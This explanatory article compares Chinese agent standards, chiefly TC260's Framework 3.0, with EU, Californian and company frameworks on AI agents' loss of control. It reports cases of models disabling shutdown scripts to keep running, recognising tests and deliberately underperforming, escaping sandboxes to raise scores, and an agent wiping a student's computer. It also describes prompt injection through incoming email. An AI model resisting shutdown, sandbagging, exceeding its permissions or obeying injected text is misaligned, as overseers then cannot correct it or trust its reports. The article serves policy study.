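# How Chinese Technical Standards and Western Frameworks Handle AI Agents' Loss of Control

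## What agent loss of control means and who writes the rules

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, acting through tools such as a browser, a file system or an online account. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an agent cannot direct, limit or stop it. Regulators, standards committees and AI companies in China, the United States and Europe are now writing rules against it. Their documents range from statutes to non-binding guides. The phrase "loss of control" covers events ranging from a wrongly deleted file to the end of human authority over machines.

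### The parts of an agent

The owner of a mailbox might tell an AI agent to clear out the newsletters and answer this week's meeting invitations. A language model reads the instruction and chooses a first step, such as searching for messages with an "unsubscribe" link. The model can only produce text, so it needs a tool, here a small program that runs the search and returns the results. The model reads them, picks the next tool (delete, reply, open the calendar) and repeats the cycle until it judges the job finished. The agent keeps a memory of what it has done, and many products also store notes between sessions, such as the owner's dislike of Friday meetings. The mail account's permissions determine whether the agent can only read messages or can also send or permanently delete them.

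Most of the danger comes from how these parts combine. If a chatbot misunderstands the word "newsletters", it only gives a poor answer, but an agent with permission to delete emails might delete a year of invoices. Strangers can interfere too, because the model reads incoming mail as part of its work and may follow instructions hidden in a message, which security researchers call prompt injection.

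OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that spread quickly through China in early 2026, can reach not just a mailbox but the user's whole computer. The Chinese industry alliance AIIA (2026) describes it as a hub between the language model, the local system and outside tools, with permission to run system commands, open files and operate the browser.

Official definitions of an agent are still loose. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals (quoted in Yang, 2024, *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*). Even a thermostat would arguably meet this definition. A narrower Chinese government definition from May 2026 describes an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution (translated by the newsletter Sinocism). Chinese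 also has two families of words for "agent". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) distinguishes *dàilǐ*, a proxy who acts on somebody's behalf, from *zhìnéngtǐ*, an "intelligent entity", which stresses autonomy. The main official documents of 2026 use *zhìnéngtǐ*.

### How much control people have to lose

Suppose the mailbox agent deletes the invoices. It has exceeded its authority, but the owner can restore the folder and remove the delete permission in ten minutes. It is worse if the agent keeps deleting after the owner tells it to stop, and worse still if it has copied the account's password to a rented server and continues from there after the owner shuts the laptop. In the most extreme case, nobody anywhere can switch the system off.

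Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) tries to put such cases on one scale. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deception and related behaviour, reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them and compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). Three bands came out:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
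- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The invoices are clearly a deviation. But the scale has a weakness for anyone writing rules about agents, because it ranks incidents by their outcomes. An agent that ignores a stop command but happens to do no damage would rank at the bottom or not at all, even though it is more alarming than the clumsy deletion.

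Definitions in official use also differ over whether the loss has to last. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU code of practice requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a loss lasting an hour might count. The paper also records a distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines its overseers, and passive loss of control, in which the overseers stop overseeing. An owner who clicks "approve" on every request from the mailbox agent without reading it has gone some way toward passive loss of control, even if the agent has not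 misbehaved.

The term is even less settled in China. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. The glossary is part of a project with a diplomatic purpose. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington exchanged 20 AI risk terms at unofficial talks in Munich in February 2025, and each side then defined nine of them so that the other would know what it meant.

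Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote the entry on loss of control, proposes that it occurs when a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or when people cannot exercise effective oversight and intervention. This definition is very broad, because any malfunction, including the lost invoices, meets the first condition. The second condition is close to the EU wording. Li then lists narrower uses that do not fit together well. One is "behavioural loss of control", from a 2025 Chinese white paper on agents, in which an agent leaves its preset course with unpredictable *physical* consequences. That would seem to exclude the mailbox. (The related phrase "agent behavioural loss of control", 智能体行为失控, now appears among the leading risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.) Another is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical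 weapons, where extremists learn from a model how to build them. English-speaking specialists would normally call that misuse. A Chinese and an American official could therefore agree to cooperate on "loss of control" but mean different events.

Li at least starts from control and treats its loss as the opposite. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writers skip that step. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety, and the goals of any subsystem must agree sufficiently with their own.

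The mailbox owner can fail on several of these counts. They may not see what the agent deletes, or may see it too late to intervene. The agent may also process a thousand messages a minute when one person can check ten. None of this requires superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. Their definition concerns people's control over their own goals and does not require control over the AI system. A committee can write a technical standard for the loop, though not for people's control over their goals. Such a standard can require activity records so that people can see what the agent does, approval rules so that they decide, and a stop function so that they can intervene.

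### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) means both "safety", which in AI usually refers to accidents and the system's own behaviour, and "security", which refers to attackers, so translators have to choose between them. On the bilingual cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the word is translated as "Safety" in the title and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. A Chinese list of *ānquán* risks can therefore put a hijacked password near a model that refuses to shut down, two problems that English-language institutions often give to different teams.

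### Chinese documents and the bodies behind them

The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails one. A breach brings civil liability and an entry in the company's credit record, and prosecution if it amounts to a crime. The state may write mandatory standards only to protect health, life, property, national security or the environment, or to meet the basic needs of economic and social management. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or delegates the approval.

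In July 2026 China's national standards agency added a mandatory standard for agents, *Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications*, to its drafting plan. Yi (2026) reports in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and AI regulator, is in charge of the standard, which will cover agents that serve the public. The telecoms company China Mobile leads the drafting with the standards institute CESI and CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), written for Europe's standards organisations, records objections from some in the standards community that the technology is immature, that early binding rules could hinder innovation, and that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent". The last objection has some force, given how loose the definitions are.

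Recommended national standards (GB/T) come next, and the state only encourages companies to adopt them. They can still become binding, because the Standardization Law requires a company to announce which standards it follows and makes it liable if its products fall short of them. Individual ministries issue industry standards, which are also recommended. According to DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has consulted on plans for several industry standards that concern agents, including one on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

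Ministry opinions set policy for lower-level officials and announce what rules will follow, but carry no penalties of their own. The CAC, MIIT and the state planning commission (NDRC) issued opinions on agents on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The opinions contain the official definition of an agent and support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

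Practice guides are lighter than standards and quicker to issue. The secretariat of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issues them to explain standards and respond to current events, according to the preface to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). The response to OpenClaw shows how quickly a guide can be drafted. MIIT's vulnerability database warned about the software on 5 February 2026, and CNCERT followed in mid-March. By that spring TC260 had a draft practice guide on installing, using and removing it, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records that on 1 July the committee issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, and that on 29 July it opened a two-week consultation on a practice guide to agent interaction. A guide can also lead to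 a proposed national standard, and SESEC describes one on household cameras that did.

Two further types have little force. "Guiding technical documents" (GB/Z), roughly what international bodies publish as technical reports, cover matters that are not ready for a full standard. They include the eight-part GB/Z 185-2026 series on how agents identify, find and communicate with one another, although *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) calls the parts national standards, as does most of the Chinese press. Association standards, such as the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), bind only those who choose them.

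Framework 3.0 has no fixed place in this order. It is guidance, but in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. A firm that the CAC supervises would be unwise to treat it as optional.

TC260, which wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance, is China's most influential AI standards body, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). In March 2026 it set up a separate working group for AI, WG9, whose name SESEC translates as "AI Security" and Concordia as "AI Safety". Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9, and its 89 member organisations include the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is TC260's secretariat and led the GB/Z 185 series.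 The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, tests models and supplies one of WG9's vice-chairs. The regulator, the ministry and the two institutes therefore work through the same committee, which helps to explain why a warning can become a draft guide within weeks.

### Western documents

Statutes are the strongest Western instruments. The EU's AI Act (2024) applies across the Union, and California's SB 53 (2025) covers developers of the most powerful models. Below the AI Act are harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft at the European Commission's request. These standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published their references, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. A company that doesn't follow them has to prove that it meets those requirements.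 The EU's 2025 code of practice carries less legal weight. Developers of general-purpose models can sign it and use it to show that they comply, but signing doesn't give them a presumption of compliance.

Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is not similarly tied to a federal AI law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary, and the agency cannot punish anyone who ignores it.

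Company frameworks are commitments that a developer writes for itself and can change. Chin and colleagues note that the frameworks of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all address loss of control or the undermining of human control. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. This resembles the Chinese rule on announced standards, in that a company chooses much of what it commits to and is then legally bound by it.

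| Instrument | Date | Author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications | On the drafting plan since July 2026 | CAC, with China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT | Mandatory once in force |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | 8 May 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Government policy, no penalties |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Guidance |
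| Guidelines on deploying and using agents | 1 July 2026 | TC260 | Guidance |
| Practice guide on agent interaction | Draft, 29 July 2026 | TC260 | Guidance once final |
| GB/Z 185 series on agent interconnection | Mid-2026 | CESI as lead drafter | Guiding technical document |
| T/SIA 065 on agent behaviour | 10 October 2025 | China Software Industry Association | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Binding |
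| California SB 53 | 2025 | California legislature | Binding |
| EU code of practice | 2025 | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Voluntary, a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | NIST | Voluntary |
| Company safety frameworks | Various | Each developer | Self-imposed, enforceable in part under SB 53 |

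## China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. The Chinese text is 48 pages long and covers subjects from false chatbot answers to foreign export controls on chips. Loss of control appears in the preface, in one of the five governing principles and under all three headings of the risk classification.

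### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

The committee has published a version every September since 2024. According to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the first was meant to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that Version 1.0 focused on two kinds of risk, those inherent in the technology and those that come from applying it. Version 2.0 put more emphasis on "derived" risks, meaning wider effects such as those on employment and ethics.

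China Daily (2025) reported that Version 2.0 also added a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang included the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework protects. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples of the framework's measures, such as a way to roll a model back to an earlier version, checks on third-party tools before deployment, and logs during operation. All of these would help with a misbehaving agent, but they are ordinary precautions that a careful company would want for any complex software.

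Version 3.0 keeps the earlier sequence of risk classification, technical response and governance measures, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on the CAC's WeChat account. The main addition is agents, which now have their own list of risks, as does embodied AI (robots and other machines driven by AI models). Wen dates the change behind this addition to late 2025, when models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Wen sees this as a structural shift because internet regulators used to deal mainly with things people had put online from the physical world, and now an agent's online actions can affect the physical world.

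Principle 1.5 of the new version, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", names just one prominent risk, the loss of control over agents' behaviour. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. The preface says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models improve themselves recursively, and calls for vigilance because the technology may exceed what humans can foresee and control. This is strong language for a Chinese standards committee, but the same document makes promoting AI innovation its "first priority", and principle 1.1 promises developers room to make and correct mistakes.

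### What the Chinese term covers

Principle 1.5 does not define agent behavioural loss of control. The closest thing to a definition is an entry on models whose behaviour "departs from expectation". TC260 describes a model that breaks rules to finish a task, by taking system permissions or outside resources without authorisation or by bypassing safety protections. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions.

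A box beside the entry describes three kinds of reported case without naming any company. Some models kept working after a user ordered a shutdown, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a more favourable assessment. A third group broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. According to TC260, such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control or interrupt a system's operations and whether they can trust its test results.

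This entry requires neither serious damage nor a lasting loss, so it covers the disobedient but harmless agent that barely counts on Apollo's scale. In that respect it is close to the EU code of practice, but it describes what the model does, whereas the EU wording describes what people can no longer do. The Chinese entry is easier to turn into a test because a tester can look for the listed behaviours one by one. Its weakness is that it does not cover an owner who has stopped paying attention to a well-behaved agent. The nearest match among the agent risks is "over-authorisation".

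TC260 sorts all AI risks into inherent, application and derived risks, and aspects of loss of control appear in each group.

| Risk | Group | What it includes | Best placed to act (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that departs from expectation | Inherent | Taking permissions or resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, refusing instructions | Model developer |
| Identity and permissions | Application, agents | Hijacked credentials, impersonation, over-authorisation | Organisation deploying the agent |
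| Reasoning and planning | Application, agents | Misread intentions, departures from the planned path, hijacked goals | Model developer and agent builder |
| Tool use | Application, agents | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated tool responses, overloaded resources | Agent builder and tool supplier |
| Memory | Application, agents | Improper retention, distortion, contamination, theft | Agent builder and operator |
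| Autonomous cyberattack | Application, cybersecurity | An attack that an agent starts on its own in pursuit of a legitimate task | Developer, operator and network defenders |
| AI leaving human control | Derived | The possibility that AI escapes human control altogether | Governments and developers |

The mailbox agent from the previous section could fall under most of these rows. If it mistakes invoices for newsletters, it has misread its owner's intention, and its permission to delete them permanently was probably excessive. If a stranger's email gives it a new goal, the problem is a hijacked plan. If it refuses to stop, it belongs in the inherent group, and if it keeps running on a rented server that nobody can access, it begins to resemble the derived risk.

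Some entries in the table fall outside what an English-speaking specialist would call loss of control. Stealing a copy of an agent's memory, for example, is an ordinary data breach, and the agent may have worked correctly throughout. The table is this broad because *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". The breadth is also practical, since a poisoned tool and a badly trained model can cause the same unauthorised action, and the person monitoring the agent may not know which was responsible.

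The four agent risks oddly include nothing on groups, although software agents also work in groups. The list for embodied AI has an entry on them, covering flaws in the protocols machines use to coordinate, unplanned group behaviour and failures that spread from one machine to the next. Li Zhongrui, a researcher at the security firm DARKNAVY, argues that risks may multiply once agents can learn from one another and act together. *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (Hu Hanyan and Qin Sheng, 2026) reports Li's advice that companies should look for communication channels between agents that no developer designed. A company that checked its product only against the four agent risks could miss such a channel.

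### Who has to act

Principle 1.3 calls for clear responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. Chapter five divides its guidance in a similar way, with separate parts for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. The technical countermeasures in chapter three are instead organized by the three risk groups. The risk group TC260 assigns to a problem therefore affects which countermeasures a company will look up first and who appears to be responsible for the problem.

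An agent's loss of control can be hard to attribute to a single cause. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (Li Xinling, 2026) reports a case that Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described at a computing conference in October 2026. A student had asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. The fault could lie with the model, for going outside its instructions. It could equally lie with whoever built the agent, for letting it act outside the sandbox, or with the student, for running it on a computer that held the only copy of important data. Under the framework, the case is at once a departure from expected behaviour, a planning failure and a permissions failure.

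Classifying one event in three ways is sensible if each party then fixes its own part, but not if each can point to an entry that seems to be another party's responsibility. The classification has no rule for deciding which cause comes first, so in a real dispute a court or regulator would have to look at contracts, settings and activity records. Yu Rui, a researcher at a Ministry of Public Security institute, said at the same conference that agents cannot bear legal responsibility, so it must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind them.

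Open models complicate the division further. TC260 notes that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot repair every copy at once. A company with a closed model may be able to correct a dangerous tendency for all its customers, while a correction to a widely distributed open model depends on thousands of deployers installing it. (Closed models are also criticized, for rules that outsiders cannot inspect and users cannot adjust.) Many of China's best-known models are open, so the people running an agent will often have to do safety work that a company like OpenAI does centrally.

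The official division of labour is broader than the one among companies. Government departments are to improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. Companies carry the main responsibility and must build safety into each stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance wants industry bodies to collect cases, pass on warnings about incidents and draft association standards, some of which might later become industry or national standards.

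### Grading an agent

Classification sorts risks by kind, and grading is meant to show how much effort each risk deserves. Principle 1.2 bases the grade on a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches countermeasures to the grade. TC260 devotes Appendix 1 to the principles of grading and Appendix 2 to a risk management framework for agents. Appendix 2 is the longest of the three appendices, at nine pages, and agents are the only kind of AI system with their own appendix.

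Suppose a phone maker installs the mailbox agent on 20 million handsets. A rough grading under principle 1.2 might go like this:

- **Use:** medium. The agent handles private correspondence, which is less dangerous than running a power station, but the mail will include bank notices and letters from hospitals.
- **Level of intelligence:** fairly high. The agent plans its own steps, remembers earlier sessions and acts without asking about each message.
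- **Scale:** high. A faulty update could delete mail on millions of phones before anyone noticed.

If one person installs the same software on a laptop, the first two answers stay the same but the scale drops to almost nothing. If a hospital uses it to sort referrals, the scale is modest but the use is much more serious, because a lost message could delay treatment. The grade applies to the software in a particular setting, so one product can have several grades.

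The phone agent's risk rating then depends on how the three answers are combined. If the highest one decides, the agent is high-risk. If a company averages them, the agent gets a middling rating, and the average can hide a dangerous use on a small scale. Using the highest answer would be safer for loss of control, since a single very capable agent with the wrong access can do great harm without millions of users.

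Access is the most obvious omission from the three named dimensions. A mailbox agent that can only read messages has the same use, intelligence and scale as one that can delete them, but the second is more dangerous. The Chinese wording leaves the list open with "such as", so an assessor could add permissions. In *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying, who helps run AI safety governance work at CAICT, argues that an assessment should consider an agent's setting, the systems it connects to and the permissions it holds. Hu also argues that developers should repeat the assessment after a major update, a new tool or an increase in permissions. The phone maker would then have to reassess the mailbox agent after giving it access to payments, even if nobody had changed the model.

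Research systems are harder to grade. An experimental agent may have no customers or commercial use, so two of the three dimensions lower its grade. Yet some of the cases that worry TC260 happened during tests, where the models' abilities mattered far more than how many people used them. Hu Naying recommends grading models by capability and potential harm, and acknowledges that Chinese methods for assessing research and testing, high-risk autonomy and systems already in use still need work.

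Grades are meant to allow different treatment. Wen described the approach to CCTV News as a "dynamic balance", in which safety requirements tighten when an innovation turns out to be riskier and loosen when it turns out to be less risky. This is attractive for a technology that changes every few months. But a company needs to know when its grade has changed, and it can easily overlook a gradual increase in autonomy when it adds convenient features one at a time.

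### How much force the framework has

The framework itself is not binding. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes version 1.0 as a general assessment of risks with guidance for different roles, rather than a mandatory law or regulation or a national standard. Much of version 3.0 consists of aims, and principle 1.5 contains no deadlines or numerical requirements for companies.

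The main reason to take the framework seriously is how Chinese regulators might use it. Wen's comparison with a yardstick implies that an official investigating a company after an incident can ask why it ignored risks that TC260 had publicly described. The official would still need a law or regulation to impose a penalty, but the framework would make it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent exceeding its permissions. Wen adds that customers may trust a company more if it follows the guidance voluntarily. This reason seems weaker, because few people choosing an email assistant will ask whether it follows principle 1.5, though a bank buying agents for its staff might.

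Two officials from bodies that helped to draft version 3.0 have described how checks might work. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央视新闻 that evaluation combines a company's own assessment, verification by a third party, and re-examination and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacks regular specialist testing for poisoned training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's guardrails. Without agreed tests, the framework's criteria are of limited use to inspectors.

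China also has too many large language models for regulators to examine every agent built on them. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000. Most of the work will therefore fall to the companies, and official attention will go to large platforms and to products that have already caused trouble.

Regulators have so far focused enforcement elsewhere. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. These are easier to police because an inspector can see whether a video carries a label, but has to reconstruct a long chain of actions to find out whether an agent exceeded its authority. The mandatory standard on agent applications, now on the drafting plan, could change this, and its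 drafters can draw on the framework's list of risks. Until that standard takes effect, how much the framework influences agents will depend mostly on what companies guess the CAC expects of them.

### How urgent Chinese experts think the risk is

Researchers at the American developer Anthropic warned that AI could escape human control, and their warnings attracted attention in China just as version 3.0 came out. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks. Chinese specialists agree less on how close the danger is, or whether the agent itself is its main source.

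CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has treated safety largely as a condition for spreading AI through the economy. The preface to its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), published in January, describes embedding a "safety core" in the "flywheel" of development and offers industry a framework for practical action. Hu Naying is noticeably more worried in an article published in October, after a series of disclosures that agents had entered real systems during tests. Even so, Hu writes that the incidents do not show AI to be generally out of control, let alone conscious.

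Hu Naying's reasoning for this is fairly careful. Fetching test answers from a public website does much less harm than breaking into a company's production system, and lumping the two together exaggerates the danger. Some tests also switched off protections that ordinary customers would have had. Behaviour that looks deceptive does not prove that a model has intentions like a person's. Hu is more cautious on this last point than TC260, whose entry on autonomous cyberattack describes an agent spontaneously forming an "intention" to attack.

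The argument about missing protections is sound for everyday products. It is less reassuring about the tests themselves, because safeguards on the public version do not protect a company whose server an experimental agent has entered. Hu Naying's article still calls for action before such risks spread widely, and for independent testing of highly autonomous models before their release.

Others locate the danger in attackers. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, told the October conference that security specialists never worry about how wicked an agent is. They see it as clever but childish and very easy to mislead, and its databases and tools can all become stepping stones for an attacker, as Li Xinling reports. On this view, loss of control is mainly a new chapter in cybersecurity. Hu Xia, a leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, offered a scheme with two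 classes, inherent faults such as hallucination and the use of agents for attacks or in unsuitable high-risk fields. An agent that breaks its limits unprompted has no obvious place of its own there. (Hu Xia calls the misuse class "derived", the word TC260 uses for the wider effects of AI on society, which will not help anyone trying to compare the two.)

Li Zhongrui disagrees with the emphasis on attackers, at least for some of the recent incidents, in which nobody ordered an attack and the models cheated on their own to finish a task or get a higher score. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, separates agents that misunderstand a task from those that try every possible method to complete it, including forbidden ones. Hu Yanping considers a third kind, agents that do things unrelated to the task, the rarest and most dangerous. Hu Hanyan and Qin Sheng caution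 that some of the reported escapes happened because testers had left network access open by mistake.

An open network connection explains how an agent reached the outside world, but not why it went on once it was there. Hu Naying mentions models that judged their target might be real but continued after reasoning that it was part of the test. Poor configuration and poor behaviour both played a part. The practical advice overlaps more than the diagnoses do, since network isolation and narrow permissions help against both hijacked agents and agents that break the rules by themselves. Hu Naying says that writing "no internet access" in a prompt is no replacement for cutting the connection.

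The disagreement matters more for how companies develop models. A speaker at the October conference proposed four limits: AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, use resources but not expand them, call tools but not widen its own permissions, and improve itself but not approve its own evolution. A company deploying a mailbox agent can enforce the limits on resources and permissions with ordinary access controls. Only the laboratory that trains the model can do much about self-improvement, which is also the long-term danger in TC260's preface. That laboratory will not be able to determine when to stop from a grade based on use and scale.

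## The EU code of practice and company safety frameworks

Western documents give AI laboratories more help with deciding when to stop. The EU code of practice, California's SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks apply to developers of the most powerful models, and they address loss of control mainly by looking at what a model can do. They offer much less help to a phone maker or hospital that runs an agent on someone else's model.

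### The definition in the EU code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security that apply only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with effects that can spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations, but warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

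Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a mismatch between the model's aims and what people intend, deception, self-improvement and resistance to changes in its goals.

The code distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. An appendix lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that developers should consider. The capabilities include operating autonomously, recognising tests, evading human oversight, self-replicating and using tools. The propensities include power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would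 have. A further list covers circumstances such as the model's access to tools and the level of human oversight.

If the model behind the mailbox agent could disable a monitoring program but has never tried, it has the capability without the propensity. A weaker model that tries every day and fails has the propensity without the capability. Developers have to examine both, but the code gives capability more weight, because developers must define their risk tiers by capabilities and only *may* add propensities. This is probably the safer choice, since a new prompt or a little more training can change a model's propensities. But a model that detects a test could hide either one. The code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it, and TC260's framework includes the same behaviour among its reported cases.

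### From a list of risks to a decision

Before releasing the mailbox agent's model, its developer would go through four steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Loss of control is always on the list, so the developer writes scenarios for it, such as the model carrying on from a rented server after the owner shuts the laptop.
2. It analyses each risk. It collects data on past incidents, tests the model, works out how the scenario could come about, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be as simple as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.
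3. It compares the results with its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case, for example, the tests failed to bring out everything the model can do.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

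The last rule covers a model's development and internal use as well as its sale. This matters for loss of control because an experimental agent can do damage before it is sold. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which should at least make surprises less likely.

The code does not specify how much risk is too much. Each developer sets its own limit and has to justify it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. Two companies could therefore get the same test results, make opposite decisions and both comply with the code.

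This chapter applies to model providers, not to AI systems built on their models, so the phone maker has no duties under it. The model's developer must still consider the software that others will foreseeably build around the model. For example, a developer who knows that customers will give the model access to their email can't test it only as a chatbot.

### California's wording

SB 53 covers loss of control under "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct by the model, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would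 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The words "or user" widen the clause. A mailbox agent that ignores its owner's order to stop has evaded a user's control, even if the developer can still switch off the model. But it would be hard to argue that the lost invoices could lead to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The statute also treats a model's deception of its developer to subvert the developer's controls as an incident, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

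Companies that operate in both the EU and California have to satisfy both laws. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, and it combines the two definitions. It adds two things to the EU wording: evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be one of the four crimes. The result is broader than either source because it includes crimes, which the EU text does not mention, as well as modifying a model, which is absent from the Californian text.

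### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version in early December. Two of its thresholds concern loss of control.

The misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. In response,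 the company publishes reports every three to six months on its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the remaining risk.

The second threshold concerns automated research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

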